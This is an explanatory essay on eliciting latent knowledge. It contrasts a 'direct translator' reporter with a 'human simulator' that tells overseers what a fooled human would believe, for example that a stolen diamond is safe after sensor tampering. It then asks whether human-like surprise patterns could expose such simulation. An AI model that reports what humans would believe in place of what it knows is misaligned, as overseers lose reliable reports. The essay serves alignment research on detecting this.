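# Human-like surprise as evidence that an AI reporter is simulating a human observer

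## Predictors, reporters and simulated human answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions truthfully about facts that it represents but its users cannot see. A model may come to represent such facts by learning to forecast events. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its name and standard example.

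The main concern is a model that answers as a human onlooker would. Onlookers miss things, so events that the forecasting model rated as likely can surprise them. A model that copies an onlooker's answers should also copy the onlooker's surprise, which raises the question of whether that surprise could reveal the copying.

### The vault

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so an AI system does. Its main component is the *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the system carries out one whose forecast looks good to people.

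People judge the outcome from a camera's picture, which looks the same whether a sequence of actions keeps the diamond safe, leaves a fake on the pedestal, or ends with a robber tampering with the camera. Extra cameras help only until some plan defeats them too.

Yet the predictor's internal state has to reflect the trick. Suppose the camera will keep showing a diamond only because a robber is about to put a screen in front of the lens, and the screen later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts both the normal picture and the rip must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the model, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer people's questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

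Whether the camera shows a diamond at noon is an *observable event*, because the sensor record is enough to establish it. Whether the object on the pedestal is the real diamond is a *hidden fact*, which the record does not establish. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction using causal diagrams. A variable is latent for anyone who does not directly observe it, and developers cannot base their feedback directly on a variable that is latent for them. More data does not always help. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its laser range readings to both a human and an AI system. The human cannot interpret the points, but the AI system may have good guesses about the shape and distance of the objects around the drone.

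ARC's report describes what a good reporter would do by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Christiano and colleagues admit that real models are messier, but a training method that fails in this simple case is unlikely to work on real models.

ARC wants the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which states in human terms what the predictor's state implies. The owner thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor may instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. A direct translator would search those points for the diamond and report its location in the owner's terms. When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was this mapping between an AI system's model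 of the world and a human's.

The feared outcome is a *human simulator*, a reporter that works out what a human observer would believe and gives that as its answer. From the predictor, it takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the rest of the video, and runs them through a model of human reasoning. It ignores the rest of the predictor's state, including whatever part reflects the tampering. If a robber fools the camera well enough to fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

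### Why training does not separate the two reporters

People can grade only the answers they can check, so the obvious training set consists of easy cases. In these cases, a weak AI system runs the vault, any tampering is crude, and labellers who have seen the video and the actions are sure of what happened.

Take one clip from such a set. The diamond sits on its pedestal all day, and the labeller writes "yes, still there". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's state and answers yes. The human simulator works out that a person watching would say yes, and answers yes. In the next clip a thief walks off with the diamond in plain view, and both reporters answer no, one because the diamond has gone and the other because a person would say so. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Here the loss is the same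 for both reporters on every clip, so the labels give no reason to end up with one and not the other. (This takes for granted that the predictor itself is right about the easy cases. Where it is wrong and the labeller is right, the direct translator loses out.)

Which reporter emerges then depends on the bias of the training method itself, for instance towards simpler models. That bias may well favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. Its complexity depends only on how complicated human reasoning is, while a direct translator's depends on the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated the predictor could become. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the outcome as close to a coin flip when the list of answers contains no mistakes. More generally, Friedl and colleagues proved that no training based purely on feedback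 about behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is perfect.

When some labels are wrong, the two reporters no longer have the same training loss, and the human simulator's is lower. Suppose that in one clip out of 10,000 the thief leaves a good glass copy on the pedestal, and the labeller is fooled and writes "yes". The human simulator also answers "yes", because it only reproduces what the labeller would say, and it is not penalised. The direct translator correctly answers "no", which training counts as an error.

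The tolerable error rate depends on how many labels the method needs. If 10,000 are enough to learn the direct translator, Christiano and colleagues estimate that an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable; a billion labels would require a rate of roughly one in a billion. They are fairly optimistic about reaching such rates. Among other things, they suggest penalising an answer only when a person can see that some alternative is plainly better, which would prevent many undeserved penalties for the direct translator.

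That suggestion is hard to apply to probabilities. If the reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it does stay, that single case can't show whether 10% was a worse answer than 90%, since unlikely things do happen. Their solution is to have the reporter answer about one sampled outcome at a time, and to get the probability by counting its answers over many samples. A reporter's *stated confidence*, the probability it gives in its answer, may therefore come either from a number in the answer or from a count of this kind.

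### Probability, surprisal and calibration

Comparing a reporter's confidence with a predictor's requires some elementary tools from probability theory. An invented log from the vault is enough to show how they work.

The camera picture goes black for a while on 12 of the 1,000 nights in the log, so without other information the probability of a blackout is 1.2%. The picture flickers at dusk on 50 nights, and 10 of the 12 blackouts happen on those nights. The probability of a blackout *given* a flicker is therefore 10 in 50, or 20%, written P(blackout | flicker) = 0.2. Given no flicker, it is 2 in 950, or about 0.2%. Learning whether the picture flickered moves the probability a long way up or down, but only for someone who realises that the flicker matters.

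*Surprisal* measures how unexpected an event was in the light of the probability someone had given it. It is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of that probability, and its unit is the bit:

surprisal = −log₂(probability given to the event that occurred)

An event with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit of surprisal when it happens, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. An event with a probability of 2% carries about 5.6 bits, and a certain event carries none. Surprisal depends only on the probability assigned beforehand and doesn't require a feeling of astonishment, so it applies to a model as readily as to a person.

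*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of 100 events is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of them happen. If only 60 happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Judging calibration requires many cases, which is why one surviving diamond could not show whether 10% was a bad answer.

Two forecasters can both be well calibrated and still disagree. For example, one guard at the vault might never have connected the flicker with the blackouts, and so give a 1.2% chance of a blackout every night. A second guard who has made the connection might give 20% after a flicker and 0.2% otherwise. Both would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 nights, but their surprisal would differ when a blackout came.

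| Kind of night | Blackouts | First guard's surprisal | Second guard's surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker at dusk | 10 | 6.4 bits | 2.3 bits |
| No flicker | 2 | 6.4 bits | 8.9 bits |

The better-informed guard is less surprised by ten of the blackouts but more surprised by the other two, because the guard had good reason to think those two very unlikely. A poorer model of the world therefore changes which events are surprising, rather than adding a fixed amount of surprise to every event.

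### Surprise as a sign of simulation

A human observer has a poorer model of the world than the predictor, so the events that surprise the observer are not the ones the predictor gave the lowest probability. A direct translator should report the predictor's probabilities, while a human simulator should report the observer's, including the observer's surprise at events the predictor had given a high probability and the observer's confidence in wrong explanations. If people could compare the reporter's stated confidence with the predictor's own probability for the same event, the pattern of disagreement might show which kind of reporter they had.

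One complication is that ARC describes the simulator as starting from the predictor's forecast of the video and then simulating human reasoning. Such a reporter could share the predictor's expectations about what the camera will show, but hold the human observer's beliefs about why. The reporter and predictor would then disagree mostly about the hidden facts, where the predictor's probabilities are hardest to read.

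No published work appears to propose this comparison as a test in its own right. The closest thing in ARC's report is a penalty for inconsistency across inputs, one of several penalties it proposes for reporters. People run the same predictor on many situations and compare the reporter's answers. They might find that the reporter mentions tampering when a person could spot it, but not in a nearly identical situation where a person would miss it. Or they might find correlations among the answers that make more sense if the reporter uses a different model from the one behind the forecasts. An appendix works through a case of the second kind with probabilities. The evidence there is a pattern across many answers, though, and the appendix doesn't compare the reporter's confidence in one event with the predictor's.

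In another part of ARC's report, agreement with human expectations counts in the reporter's favour. Consistency there, in its simplest form, means that a reporter's probabilities should match those a person is sure of, for example that a block is very likely to be where it was a moment ago. Under the surprise idea, such agreement is suspicious, which is reasonable only for events where human expectations are poor, and someone has to identify those events first.

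The closest early statement of this idea is a footnote that mentions surprise in a simulated human. It appears in a discussion of better training data, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the onlookers, and then supplies the labels, knowing what happened. If the operator could have exploited any of a hundred software weaknesses, an ordinary onlooker will think of about three and probably miss the right one. A reporter that copies this onlooker therefore gets answers wrong in training. But a better simulator, which reasons from the evidence as well as human concepts allow, can check all hundred and get every answer right. It fails only later, when the AI system finds an attack that relies on physics no human understands, such as a harmless-looking pattern of operations that corrupts computer memory.

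Christiano and colleagues point out that a human operator could have found that attack only by luck, so the reporter would be simulating an operator "just as surprised as the observer". They use this to explain why such a reporter would fail to mention the tampering, and do not suggest looking for the surprise. They doubt that luck would be the most likely explanation for the reporter to settle on, but think a model could plausibly generalise this way because it would never have seen anything so improbable in training.

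The person a human simulator models may therefore know much more than the owner watching the screen. The closer that person's predictions are to the predictor's, the fewer events would get different odds from a direct translator and a human simulator.

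## What people find surprising and where they are overconfident

Suppose the vault's camera goes black one night and the owner learns of it the next morning. A reporter that imitates the owner must reproduce three things: the probability the owner would have given to a blackout beforehand, the surprise the owner feels at the news, and the owner's confidence afterwards in some explanation, such as a power cut. Experiments on people show that these often diverge, so they are not a single quantity.

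### Improbable events that surprise nobody

Toss a coin 30 times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. One possible result is

100100010011010011011111111100

and another is 30 zeros in a row. Each has a probability of one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, so each carries 30 bits of surprisal. Yet only the zeros would make anyone inspect the coin. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, use this pair to argue that people feel surprise when they notice a pattern where their model of the situation implies only noise. They call their measure *randomness deficiency*:

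randomness deficiency = log₂(1/P(x)) − C(x)

P(x) is the probability the model gives to outcome x, so the first term is the surprisal. C(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. The jumbled sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so the two terms nearly cancel. The zeros can be described by the phrase "Print thirty zeros". If its 18 characters count as 18 bits, a rough figure Maguire and colleagues use for illustration, the deficiency is 12. The measure also covers broken patterns. After 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, most people would find 86 more surprising than 8, because by then their model predicts that the numbers will keep counting up.

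To test the idea, Maguire and colleagues bought two computer-picked tickets for the Irish National Lottery, which draws 6 numbers from 45. They mixed each ticket's numbers with four decoy sequences and asked 130 students to rank the five by how likely each was to be the real ticket. One ticket was 2, 8, 11, 19, 23, 38, while the most regular decoys were sequences like 2, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12. A lottery draw is equally likely to produce any of these, so someone using only that fact would pick out the real ticket 20% of the time. The students picked out one real ticket 64% of the time and the other 66% of the time.

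That result concerns beliefs about where a sequence came from, and the experimenters avoided the word "surprise" in the instructions. A computer had also chosen the decoys for their regularity, so distrusting regular sequences was bound to help. Still, the students clearly treated equally probable sequences differently.

The coin also shows that surprisal depends on how someone describes the event. The exact arrangement of dots in a burst of static on the owner's monitor has a probability far below one in a billion, but the owner sees only "static", which may be common. Surprisal can match a person's reaction only if it is calculated for a description that the person would use.

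### Broken expectations and missing explanations

In an older family of theories, an event surprises people when it contradicts what they expected. This accounts for the coin, since nobody expects a particular jumble of heads and tails, so getting one contradicts no expectation. It also fits an experiment by the psychologists Teigen and Keren (2003), in which participants thought a runner was more likely to win when he was second behind a lead runner than when all the athletes were in one large group. But they said his victory would surprise them slightly more when he was second, perhaps because they expected the leader to win.

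Other psychologists hold that events surprise people when they are hard to explain. In *Learning From Surprise*, Munnich and Ranney (2019) sum up the two views as "I didn't expect that to happen" and "I can't explain why that happened", and think they need not contradict each other.

In *Surprise*, Maguire and Keane test the two views against each other. They gave 52 students 16 short stories, each with one of four endings, and asked them to rate how surprising the ending would be from 1 to 7. In one story, Anna sets her radio alarm for 7am because she has a job interview. Across all the stories, the expected ending (the alarm rings) averaged 1.88 and the unexpected one (it fails to ring) averaged 4.95. The unexpected ending averaged 4.46 when it included an event that made it possible, such as a power cut during the night, and 5.04 when it included an irrelevant detail, such as a good night's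 sleep.

Perhaps the students had taken the power cut as given and changed their expectations. To test this, Maguire and Keane ran a second experiment with 55 other students and moved the power cut into the story for some readers. Surprise at the silent alarm was 3.58 in that version, compared with 4.19 when the power cut was part of the ending and 4.91 when there was no mention of one. The readers of the combined ending had evidently not treated the power cut as something they already knew.

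A power cut together with a silent alarm is less probable than a silent alarm alone, which could have many other causes, but the combination surprised people less. The effect was modest, about half a point, and a silent alarm explained by a power cut was still far more surprising than an alarm that rang, so expectation clearly matters too.

Explanations seem to reduce surprise more when people are given them than when people think of their own. In *Understanding Surprise*, Maguire, Maguire and Keane divided 95 students into three groups. The first group only rated how surprising the endings were, and the second wrote down a plausible reason for each ending before rating it. The third rated the endings together with the most common reasons from the second group, such as flat batteries in the alarm clock. Averaged over expected and unexpected endings, the groups' scores were 3.52, 3.35 and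 2.88, and only the third group's was significantly lower than the others. The second group could think of good reasons but apparently remained unsure that they were right.

Foster and Keane (2013) got a different result in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*. Their 40 students read, for example, about a swimmer whose skin had turned either red or turquoise. They rated their surprise at 3.92 out of 7 for outcomes like the red skin, which most people can readily explain, and 5.73 for outcomes like the turquoise skin. Students who had to explain the outcome gave lower ratings (4.40) than those who answered comprehension questions about the story (5.27). A second experiment with 60 students found the same effect at about half the size. The comprehension questions may have kept people from looking for explanations, which would account for some of the disagreement with the earlier study.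 In both studies, though, people were less surprised when an explanation was readily available.

In the vault example, the wording of a question may therefore change a human simulator's answer. If a robber disables the camera during a thunderstorm, the owner may find "lightning struck and the picture went black" less surprising than "the picture went black", because lightning would explain the black picture. People make the corresponding mistake with probabilities. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), participants read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and often judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. A simulator that copied this mistake would give inconsistent probabilities.

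Surprise also depends on whether people estimate a figure before they learn it. Munnich and Ranney describe a study in which US residents were told that there were 145 road deaths per million people in 2005 and then estimated the rate for 2010. Of these participants, 79% thought the rate had risen, and the median estimate was 190. It had fallen to 106, and the typical participant was "very surprised" to learn this. People who saw the true figure without estimating it first were typically only "slightly surprised".

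*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to feel that one would have known the answer all along. It also affects confidence in explanations. In a study by Arkes and colleagues (1988), neuropsychologists who were told the correct diagnosis for a case overstated how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Asking them for one reason in favour of each possible diagnosis reduced the bias considerably. A reporter imitating a person who already knows the outcome could therefore show too little surprise, so a fair comparison needs the probability it gave before the event.

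### Overprecision and later surprise

*Overprecision* is being more certain that a belief is accurate than one's record warrants. Overprecise people are wrong more often than they expect, so they should be surprised often. Moore and Schatz (2020) tested this prediction in three studies, reported in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*.

In the first study, 446 American online workers guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs and gave the probability that each guess was within 10 pounds. Their average confidence was 66%, but only 36% of the guesses were that close. After seeing each true weight, they rated their surprise from 0 to 100. For every extra 10 points of confidence, surprise was about 6 points higher when the guess was wrong and about 6 points lower when it was right.

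Overprecision likewise makes mistakes more surprising and successes less so. Someone who is 66% sure of each guess but right only 36% of the time has a surprisal of about 1.6 bits when wrong and 0.6 bits when right. A person with the same skill who correctly gives each guess a 36% chance has about 0.6 bits when wrong and 1.5 bits when right.

In Moore and Schatz's second study, 115 people guessed ten more weights and predicted ten bingo balls numbered 1 to 100. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and, for each guess, gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. In the third study, 151 people guessed weights and the number of heads in ten coin flips. A coin guess counted as right if it was within one of the true number.

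| Study and task | Mean surprise when right | Mean surprise when wrong | Correlation of confidence with surprise when right | Correlation when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weights | 28.6 out of 100 | 60.6 out of 100 | −0.47 | 0.45 |
| 2, bingo balls | 2.40 out of 7 | 3.31 out of 7 | −0.43 | 0.45 |
| 2, weights | 2.42 out of 7 | 5.57 out of 7 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| 3, coin flips | 2.62 out of 7 | 4.20 out of 7 | −0.18 | 0.21 |
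| 3, weights | 3.17 out of 7 | 4.87 out of 7 | −0.37 | 0.09 |

People found mistakes more surprising than successes in every task. The link between a person's confidence and their surprise at a mistake was much less consistent, and it almost disappeared in the later weight tasks. A simulator could therefore copy people's confidence accurately and still predict their surprise poorly.

How the questions were asked also mattered. In the second study, participants' 50% ranges contained the right answer about two-thirds of the time, so they were underconfident by that measure, and the width of a range didn't reliably predict surprise. In the third study, participants were right in 61% of coin rounds and 40% of weight rounds. Their confidence averaged 55.5% and didn't differ reliably between the two tasks, so they were underconfident about the coins and overconfident about the weights.

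There is no objective measure of how surprised people should be by their errors, so in the third study Moore and Schatz had about half the participants predict their own surprise before each round. These participants reported more surprise than they had predicted after wrong answers (4.77 against 3.61) and less after right answers (3.30 against 3.78). Judged by their own predictions, then, they were surprised enough by their mistakes. It is less clear that people learned from their mistakes, because greater surprise preceded lower confidence in the next round in the third study but not in the second.

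### Events nobody had thought of

The people in these studies knew what kinds of outcome were possible. An observer of the vault may never have imagined some of them, such as the attack on computer memory in ARC's report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in a hypothesis H after an event E, then gives no guidance:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If the observer gave E a probability of zero, the formula divides by zero. The observer's surprisal also has no finite value, because it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

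The economists Karni and Vierø have proposed a rule for such cases called *reverse Bayesianism*. When a new possibility appears, people should reduce all their old probabilities by the same proportion to make room for it. Suppose an urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and someone unexpectedly adds some red ones. Observers may not know how many red marbles there are, but they should still consider black and white equally likely to be drawn.

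Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested this rule with 344 participants. Each participant watched 20 draws from an urn that held only two prizes, 80 and 190 tokens, and then estimated the chance of drawing each prize. The experimenters next drew a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens from a second urn and emptied that urn into the first. The participants then estimated the chances of all three prizes.

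Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 participants divided the full 100% between the two prizes they had seen. The experimenters had told some of them that there were only two prizes, so for them this was correct. But 193 other participants had heard that new prizes might be added at any point, and only 6 of them left any probability for prizes they hadn't seen. After the surprise, 27 did.

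In three of the four versions of the experiment, the ratio between the two old prizes showed no systematic change, as the rule requires. The exception was the version in which participants had been warned about new prizes and then saw the high one. Only about a fifth of individual participants kept their ratio exactly constant, while the others moved it up or down, usually by a little.

In a second experiment, 174 people drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colours to expect. After every draw, they had to say how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of colours they had not yet seen. About a third still expected a new colour after the 30th draw. People may give more weight to unknown possibilities when a question reminds them of these, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

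These participants also kept the ratios between familiar colours roughly steady on average, but they made a different error. Suppose someone reserves 10 marbles for unseen colours and then draws the first green one. Becker and colleagues reason that the estimate for green plus the new reserve should still come to 10. Participants' totals instead rose by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3, and by more when they had already seen more colours. Some rise is reasonable, since drawing a green marble is evidence that unseen colours were more common than the person had thought.

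All of this assumes that the old model of the world remains part of the new one. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, adds cases in which the whole situation might have changed. In those cases, people eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. An owner who discovers one fake camera picture might likewise stop trusting all the earlier pictures, and a faithful simulator would have to reproduce that loss of trust too.

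### Reading the odds and learning them by experience

People also treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half pressed two buttons as often as they liked, and each press showed one sample outcome. They then chose which gamble to play for money.

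One choice was between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble yields slightly more on average, but 20% of the time it yields nothing. Only 36% of the students who had read the odds took it, compared with 88% of those who had sampled. Another choice was between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3. The 2.5% chance was chosen by 64% of the readers but only 12% of the samplers. The readers acted as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, and the samplers acted as if it were less likely.

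Much of the difference came from small samples. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds would suggest. Similarly, the vault camera in the log described earlier goes black on 1.2% of nights, so a guard who has worked 30 nights has about a 70% chance of never having seen a blackout. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with only 59% for the first half.

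Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount an objection by Fox and Hadar (2006) that the difference between choices from description and choices from experience is due to sampling error. On that view, people who rarely saw the event responded sensibly to what they had seen, and no special attitude to rare events is needed to explain their choices. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that sampling error from small samples was the largest cause of the difference, but that some difference remained even when this error was practically eliminated.

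These experiments measured people's choices, not the probabilities they would state. Hertwig and colleagues point out that someone could estimate the odds of a rare event correctly and still give it too little weight when choosing. Because a reporter answers questions rather than making bets, the evidence applies best where people's estimates are themselves wrong, as with a guard who has never seen a blackout.

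People therefore overestimate the probability of some rare events and underestimate that of others, and a human simulator should do the same. Suppose the predictor gives a certain kind of camera failure a probability of 2%, or 5.6 bits of surprisal. An owner who has just read a vivid brochure about such failures might put the probability at 10%, or only 3.3 bits. A guard who has seen only uneventful nights might put it at 0.2%, or 9 bits. A reporter that simulated the guard would look more surprised than the predictor, but one that simulated the owner would look less surprised, so a check only for excess surprise would miss it.

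## How a simulated observer's confidence differs from the predictor's probability

A guard may badly misjudge how often the camera fails, but a reporter that simulates the guard won't necessarily show that error in its answers. Whether it does depends on where the reporter uses the guard's probabilities and where it uses the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues explain this in an appendix, using short programs for both reporters in a world simple enough to describe completely.

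### The two reporters as formulas

That world is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The people in this imagined world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they have learned to infer objects from changes in these counts. One such object is the glider, a group of five live cells that drifts diagonally.

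The predictor has access to the rules. Its internal state is a set of possible histories of the whole grid, each with a probability, and it discards any history that conflicts with the counts so far. People then ask the reporter for the probability that a given object is in a given place at a given time.

The direct translator knows which pattern of cells corresponds to each object. It goes through the histories and adds up the probabilities of those in which the pattern is in the right place at the right time. If P stands for the predictor's probabilities, s for a history and A for the statement in question, its answer is

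translator(A) = Σₛ P(s) × [A is true in s]

where the bracket is 1 if A is true in that history and 0 if it is not.

The human simulator goes through the same histories but extracts only the counts that people would see in each one, o(s). It then works out how strongly a person who saw those counts would believe A. If H stands for the person's probabilities, its answer is

simulator(A) = Σₛ P(s) × H(A | o(s))

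(The published code starts the human's reasoning from the predictor's prior beliefs. This must be a slip, because it has just defined a separate human prior.)

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the predictor considers three histories possible, and someone asks whether a glider will cross a certain block.

| History | Predictor's probability | What people see | Is there a glider? | Person's belief in a glider |
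|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glider crosses | 60% | Count rises by five | Yes | 95% |
| Other cells cross | 30% | Count rises by five | No | 95% |
| Nothing crosses | 10% | No change | No | 0% |

The direct translator answers 60%. The human simulator answers about 86% (0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 0%), because a person can't tell the first two histories apart and nearly always assumes a glider in either.

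### Why observable events show no gap

Suppose someone asks whether the count will rise by five. The direct translator adds the probabilities of the first two histories and answers 90%. The human simulator also answers 90%, because the simulated person sees the count rise in those two histories and is certain that it rose, and in the third the person is certain that it did not.

The same thing happens with any observable event. If the sensor record settles whether A is true, a person who has seen the record gives A a probability of 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. H(A | o(s)) then equals the bracket in the translator's formula for every history, so the two sums are identical. Christiano and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their code. People's errors in forecasting what the camera will show do not affect the result, because the simulator uses only what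 they would believe after seeing each possible outcome.

The result requires people to read the record correctly and to give every possible record some probability. If a record they considered impossible occurred, the code would rule out every explanation and have nothing left to average. The people in the Game of Life example avoid this with two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable", for patterns that confuse them.

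The simulated person must also accept the predictor's forecast unchanged. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares two ways of handling uncertain evidence that differ on this point. In its example, 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15%, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. But someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80% sure that it was positive.

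Under *Jeffrey's rule*, the person accepts 80% as the new probability that the test was positive. Their belief that the patient has the disease is then a weighted average of the two possible conclusions, 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or about 12%. The human simulator's formula also takes a weighted average, using the predictor's forecast to weight the conclusions that human reasoning would reach. Under *Pearl's method*, the person treats the 80% as evidence and combines it with what they already believed. Because only about 6% of tests come out positive, the doubtful reading raises the probability of disease to only about 3%.

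Pearl's method also changes the person's belief about the test result itself, to about 20% instead of 80%. A simulator built this way would treat the predictor's forecast as somewhat unreliable evidence and weigh it against human expectations, so its probabilities would differ from the predictor's even for what the camera will show. ARC's code clearly follows the first pattern, but a trained reporter might not.

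### Where a gap can appear

For hidden facts, the record leaves room for people and the predictor to interpret it differently. Grouping together the histories that look the same to people gives the size of the gap:

simulator(A) − translator(A) = Σₒ P(o) × [H(A | o) − P(A | o)]

Here P(o) is the predictor's probability that people see record o, and the bracket is the disagreement about what that record means. The confidence gap is the average of these disagreements, weighted by P(o). If people are 20 points too confident about the diamond after one kind of picture and 20 points too doubtful after another that is equally likely, the two errors cancel. Mistakes about rare pictures also have little effect on the average. If the predictor expects a picture once in a thousand nights, even a total misreading of it shifts the average by at most 0.1 percentage points.

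A gap can appear for observable events too, if the simulated person has not yet seen the outcome. Take the guard who never connected the flicker at dusk with the blackouts. Asked after a flicker whether the camera will go black, a simulator of ARC's kind answers 20%, because it takes its possible nights from the predictor. A simulator that imitates the guard's own forecast answers 1.2%. Its formula has no average over outcomes:

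forecast simulator(A) = H(A | what people have seen so far)

Which of these simulators emerges depends on the training questions. In Christiano and colleagues' more detailed predictor design, one part of the model predicts what will happen from the video so far and the proposed actions. Another part infers what happened after receiving the rest of the video. The reporter learns from these inferences, and the person who grades its answers has seen the whole video, so training encourages it to imitate someone who knows the outcome. To learn to imitate a person's forecasts, it would probably need labels from people who had not yet seen the outcome.

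People can also ask how surprising an event was after it has happened. To answer, even a simulator that has seen the outcome would have to reconstruct what a person expected beforehand. But the question is ambiguous. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. In its example, someone expects a warm, sunny morning because of the weather forecast, then opens the curtains to find snow. They may be surprised because their expectation was wrong, or because they now have to change how much they trust the forecast.

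The first is *prediction surprise*, and surprisal is one measure of it. The second belongs to what Modirshanechi and colleagues call *information gain surprise*, which measures how far an observation changes a person's beliefs. (Their two other groups measure how likely it is that the environment has changed, and surprise adjusted for confidence.) *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) uses a measure that simply adds surprisal to the change in belief. For a yes-or-no belief that moves from probability p to probability q, the change in bits is

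p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the belief stays the same. The two kinds of surprise can come apart, as a vault example below shows.

The question also doesn't specify who was surprised. If it means "Would this have surprised a person?", an honest reporter should say yes whenever a person would have been surprised, so its answer resembles a simulator's. The two reporters give different answers only if the question is about how likely the event was, given everything the predictor had worked out.

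### Strange correlations

The main worked example of a simulator's odd probabilities in ARC's report concerns a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. For a certain range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore has about a 2% chance of looking safe. (Christiano and colleagues note that 1% would be far too high for random actions, but the size doesn't matter for the argument.)

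Some of the plans share a property, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and so be the first step in corrupting the camera's picture. People can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but don't see why it matters. Given X, they still assign tampering a probability of 1%, while the predictor assigns it 49%. Both give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The probability that the diamond will look safe is then about 50% for the predictor and 2% for people. If it does look safe, the surprisal is 1 bit for the predictor and 5.6 bits for people.

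This difference doesn't show when someone asks a simulator of ARC's kind what the camera will show, because the simulator takes the 50% chance that the diamond will look safe from the predictor. In the half of its sampled videos where the diamond looks safe, it works out what a person would conclude. The person had thought tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely, so now considers each about 50% likely. Over all the videos, the simulator gives each a probability of 50% × 50%, or 25%. The direct translator gives 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence.

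The simulator also gives a very low probability that both events happened, because a person who has seen the picture would think so. Once the diamond looks safe, either event alone is enough to explain the picture, so evidence for one makes the other less necessary as an explanation. The table gives the probability of each combination, with the direct translator treating the two events as independent.

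| What happened | Person's own forecast | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering and successful defence | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Tampering only | 1% | 25% | 48.5% |
| Successful defence only | 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 98% | 50% | 50.5% |

If the simulator's two 25% events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time, but the simulator assigns this only a 0.25% probability. The report states 0.5%, which is the figure among videos where the diamond looks safe. The direct translator's 0.5% is what independence implies for probabilities of 49% and 1%.

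The person's own forecast contains no such correlation. The two events rarely occur together when the diamond looks safe, and neither occurs when it doesn't. Under the person's odds, the effects of these two facts on the correlation cancel exactly. The simulator makes safe-looking pictures 25 times as common as the person expects, so the effects no longer cancel.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the person considers the events independent, with probabilities a and b, and the predictor thinks a safe-looking picture k times as likely as the person does. The simulator multiplies each of the person's probabilities for a, b and both together by k, so they become ka, kb and kab. Independence would require k²ab for both together. The difference is

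kab − k²ab = k(1 − k)ab

With k = 25 and a = b = 1%, this is −0.06, which accounts for the drop from about 6% to 0.25%. If people expect safe-looking pictures more often than the predictor does, k is less than 1 and the correlation is positive. Christiano and colleagues likewise say that its direction depends on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe.

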